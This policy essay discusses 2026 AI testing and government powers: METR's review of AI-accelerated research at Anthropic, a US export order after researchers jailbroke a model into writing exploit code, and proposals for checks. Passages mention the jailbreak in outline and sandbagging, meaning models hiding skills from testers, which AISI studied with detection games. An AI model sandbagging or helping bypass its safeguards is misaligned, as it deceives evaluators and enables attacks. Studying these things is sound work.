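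AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but a country with a single testing body needs a backup for the weeks when that body can't work, either through an agreement with another country's institute or a second team at home.

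### What METR could establish about Anthropic

Evaluators need access to the company as well as the model to answer some questions, such as how much AI is already speeding up AI research. That question bears directly on AISI's fear of systems that improve themselves. METR investigated it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work in total. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment.

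METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Over a two-year planning period, that range would mean between 2.6 and 6 years of progress at the old pace. On the main index of test scores, METR's estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

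The access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which readers could not have established from the public report.

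But readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

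Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify a race. That risk is also a good reason to let a government see the full evidence. Officials with suitable clearances could read what Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusion, without revealing any of it.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this judgment on what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show that.

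Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators such as METR permanently inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close friends at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

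METR has been more willing to criticise than this might suggest. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also disclosed that a member of its autumn team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. But SE Gyges is right that METR has little authority. If a company withholds a document, METR can do little more than report the refusal.

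### Signs that testing has become a formality

The first thing to check is whether tests lead to any action. If 20 models are tested and no developer delays a launch or changes a safeguard, the models may all have been safe, or the results may be going unused. A log of what followed each test, even if many entries were "no action", would help legislators tell which explanation is right.

Another sign is a test that no longer distinguishes between models. By December, The Last Ones was too easy for the strongest models, and an institute that still relied on it would have kept producing reports while learning little about what those models could do. Testers should retire a task once the best models nearly always succeed at it, and publish it if that is safe.

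Late access is easy to measure. If developers go from handing over models four weeks before launch to four days before, testing has become part of the launch publicity. Legislators should also be suspicious if a government publishes critical results only about foreign models. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi are useful, and Americans have at least as much reason to want similar reports on the models they use most.

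The most direct check on a testing body would be for an auditor to give it a model secretly trained to hide a dangerous skill and see whether it finds the skill. AISI has already tried something similar, in a game that tested ten detection methods on models that might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A testing body should not reassure ministers about real models if it refuses to take part, or if it keeps missing the hidden skill and changes nothing.

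## Powers to intervene and checks on their use

Testers can only report what they find, so if a developer disputes that a finding is serious, the government needs some power to delay or withdraw the model. Others need a way to stop the government from misusing that power. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but ten days later his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models.

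### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards passed many questions about hacking and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

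Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

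The two sides disagree about what happened in the days before the letter. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export control was a reluctant last resort. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company wrote that the flaws were minor and already known, and that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to all of them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

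Anthropic later repeated the Amazon researchers' exploit demonstration on at least eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. If that is right, the order did not keep the demonstrated capability from Chinese intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese model. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and it tested only what the Amazon researchers had shown. A foreign intelligence service with months to work on the same weakness might have got further.

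The effects went well beyond the foreigners Lutnick had named. Anthropic had recently offered Mythos to more than 150 additional organisations, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of security teams that had just begun to use it. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that allied countries also lost a tool for their cyber defence. Those countries had no say in the decision and no obvious official to complain to.

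### Whether the law allowed it

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to stop particular chip sales to China, but never for anything this broad.

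Lutnick cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the 2018 law on emerging technologies, which also allows interim controls. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

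The largest doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export control. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

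*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's best argument. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a cyber attack might qualify even if the model itself does not. That would support blocking those instructions. To justify cutting off all foreign access, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was the point the two sides disputed. The argument also gives little reason for a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to cover a Canadian paralegal.

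On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked whether he had followed the 2018 law's steps for consulting other agencies and the public, what tests he had relied on, and whether other available models had the same ability. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. He said that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law required none for this kind of letter (S&P Global, 2026).

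Kessler also said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, it is unclear which technical finding supported a worldwide order, though there may be classified evidence that would explain it.

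### How access came back

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme had to wait longer because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

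Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, quick notice of serious "jailbreaks" (ways round a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear which changes had resolved the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly those about foreign nationals. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 when everyone else did, so their nationality was probably never the main concern, and export law was used because it was the quickest tool available.

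No court decided whether the order was legal, so the Commerce Department can try the same thing again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web (2026)), but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. OpenAI had already held back GPT-5.6 on request. A developer who has watched both episodes will not feel very free to refuse.

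The threat may get more models tested, but it could also make people less candid. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought inaccurate results could lead to such drastic action. Outside researchers who find a modest weakness in a model they depend on at work may also keep quiet if reporting it could get the model switched off worldwide.

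### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Rozenshtein and others interpret the June order in light of an earlier dispute. In late 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

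On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. These threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to the military's systems and essential to them. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

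Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them and had given it no fair hearing beforehand. Their whole written case was a four-page memorandum, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models inside military systems, but the government's lawyers later conceded that the company had none. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but not that it could impose a boycott.

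On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's label of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought the department had ample grounds to see a risk. Anthropic builds limits into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions, and had given the company prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

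The judges applied different laws, but they also seem to have understood the facts differently. Lin found that the two disputed limits on the government's own version of Claude were only written terms, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. She traced one well-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to staff using the ordinary commercial version. The best case for the Pentagon is Thayer's (2026) argument, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That seems a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a poor one for barring a company that makes tyres for army trucks from using Claude in its accounts department.

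Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court probably would. The outcome matters for civil liberties as well as procurement, because one of the uses Anthropic refused was the mass surveillance of Americans, and other suppliers will notice what happens to a company that refuses.

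### Comparing the powers

| Power | Speed | Evidence officials need | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Hours to weeks | None, if the company agrees | None needed, since the company can refuse |
| Export control letter | Immediate | An official's finding of unacceptable risk | Very limited |
| Procurement ban or supply-chain label | Days | A written finding, which courts may defer to | Courts, after about six months |
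| Mandatory incident reporting | A day to a few weeks after the event | None beforehand, as the duty applies to all | Courts, usually against a fine |
| Licensing | Weeks or months before release | The developer has to show that the model is safe | Usually a tribunal or court |

The export letter is the fastest compulsory power and the hardest to challenge. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge government agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the law, but not simply that they weighed the evidence badly. That limit may be tolerable for a shipment of chips to one buyer, but it is much less so for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

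A supply-chain label is a clumsy way to deal with a dangerous model, because it only stops the government and its contractors from using the model. Criminals and foreign spies could still use it. The label suits cases where the danger comes from the government's own dependence on a product, such as software with a backdoor.

Licensing gives officials the most control, but it also requires the most work from them. Developers would have to justify each model before releasing it, so an understaffed regulator could delay every model in the country even if it never refused a licence. The Atomic Energy Commission's growing queue for reactor permits illustrates the risk of such delays.

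### Ortega's incident regime

Mandatory incident reporting is a milder power, and California's frontier AI law already requires it of large developers. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national version, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.

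Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a reasoned argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. After release, the developer would have to report any incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then help decide how to change the developer's security and safety procedures to prevent a repeat.

The national security case is the most useful part, because it gives everyone a written claim to compare events with. If Anthropic had written that nobody could get Fable 5 to produce exploit code, the Amazon report would have contradicted this, and Anthropic would have had a day to tell the agency. If it had written that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than other public models, the same report might have supported the case. Either way, the argument would have started from that claim instead of a phone call and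 a letter on a Friday evening.

Developers would have an incentive to write vague cases that no event could contradict, so the agency would need the power to send them back. Developers could also delay the start of the 24-hour clock by describing an incident as still under investigation. The agency could catch this by asking outside researchers when they first told the company about the incident. A more basic limit is that the regime applies only after release. That is too late to withdraw an open-weight model, and the regime would miss accidents with models still used only inside a company.

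### The bills in Congress

No federal law yet tells officials when they may stop an AI model. The main proposals differ over who has to prove what.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Gupta and Reddie criticised this kind of threshold because they consider computing power a poor measure of danger.

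The Remote Access Security Act is narrower. It would settle the main legal doubt about the June order, but it has no test of how dangerous a model must be. Passing it alone would therefore make a similar order easier to defend in court, but no better justified.

In an essay in early June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside evaluators found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the evaluators who tested models would not need a licence. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already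 before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Going to court first would have prevented most of what went wrong in June. It is hard to imagine a judge finding an imminent catastrophe in the evidence that Anthropic describes. But "imminent" is a very demanding word for a danger that officials may have to judge in advance, as some rough arithmetic suggests. Say that holding a model back for 18 days costs $200 million, and that the catastrophe people fear would cost $100 billion. If the hold would halve the chance of catastrophe, it is worth its cost whenever that chance is above 0.4%:

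$200 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.004

No court would call a 0.4% chance imminent. But if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, the hold might cut the chance by only a hundredth of its value, and the chance would then have to be above 20% to justify the same delay. So the comparison with other models can matter more than how frightening the model looks alone. Anthropic kept raising this comparison in June, and the four members of Congress asked about it.

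A better law would probably have two stages. Officials could first hold a model for a week or two on credible evidence of serious danger. To hold it longer, they would have to persuade a judge with stronger evidence. For open-weight models, only the first stage matters.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

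### China's draft controls

China is also using export law, in a more conventional way. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order, by contrast, mainly affected remote users.

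China's commerce ministry would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

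A published list lets companies know which rules apply to them, which Anthropic did not know on 12 June. However, the draft would do little about the Chinese models that worry other governments most, since anyone can already download their weights. How China treats new releases will depend on how easily officials grant the simplified licences. Foreign governments could watch whether the strongest Chinese models start to be released later abroad than at home, or are no longer released for download.

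### Checks on the powers

The most basic check is a threshold that officials state in advance. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low for added ability, though it may not have been difficult to use. The criteria are sensible, but companies should not set the score at which the government acts against them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category on its export list, so that other developers could tell whether their models were affected.

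A threshold also makes favouritism easier to detect. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against a company he was fighting in court. Neither fact proves a bad motive. But if the government responds to a similar jailbreak in a model from a company it is on better terms with by phoning the company and giving it two weeks to fix the problem, legislators should ask why.

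Written reasons are a safeguard that takes little effort and shows why officials acted. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger, so Anthropic had to guess what to fix. Officials could have shown secret evidence to staff with security clearances and published a short summary later. The date of the reasons matters as much as their content. Judge Lin's ruling shows that a memorandum written after the decision gives a court very little evidence of why officials made it.

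Courts can be too slow to help. They took about six months over the supply-chain label, but the June order lasted only 18 days. British surveillance law offers a faster model. A minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs a senior judge's approval before it takes effect. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but the warrant lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. A similar rule for AI would have let Lutnick act on a Friday evening but required him to put his evidence before a judge by Wednesday. The judge would need technical help from someone chosen by neither the company nor the agency. Without it, the judge would probably defer to whichever side sounded more expert.

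Judges tend to defer when officials mention war. In April, when an appeals court refused to suspend the US government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a conflict (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Clear statutory limits would help more than relying on judges to overrule officials.

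Legislators can see secrets that courts and the public can't. The four members who wrote to Lutnick offered to hear the evidence in a classified session. They couldn't force him to attend, but committees control money, and BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million when Kessler testified. A committee could make part of such an increase depend on written answers. It would need a few staff who understand AI, since an official can easily satisfy a committee that doesn't know which test to ask about.

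Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, can examine files without waiting for a lawsuit. They could check whether the evidence for an order predated it, and whether officials had treated similar companies alike. But a president can try to remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. An inspector for AI powers would be more secure if only a court or a legislative vote could end the appointment early.

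Individual users also need protection. To catch people trying to get round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, and it has promised to share threat intelligence with the government. This may well stop some attacks, but it also creates a store of private conversations that investigators will want to search for other reasons. An order that sorts users by nationality also pushes companies to collect identity documents. Parliament or Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before accessing the data for any purpose other than security, and to publish each year how many people's data they had obtained.

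The same annual report should also state how many orders BIS issued, how long each lasted and how many it withdrew. Even these basic figures would let outsiders notice if a rare emergency power had become routine. BIS does not publish its "is informed" letters, and the public heard about this one only because Anthropic announced it. A smaller company might stay silent for fear of annoying the officials who will decide on its licence.

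Every order should also expire unless officials renew it. The temporary export category that Mayer Brown mentions already works this way, with a one-year limit that officials can extend. A year is too long for AI, because open-weight models have been catching up on cyber tasks in about half that time. Thirty days would be a better starting point, and officials should make a new comparison with other available models before each renewal.
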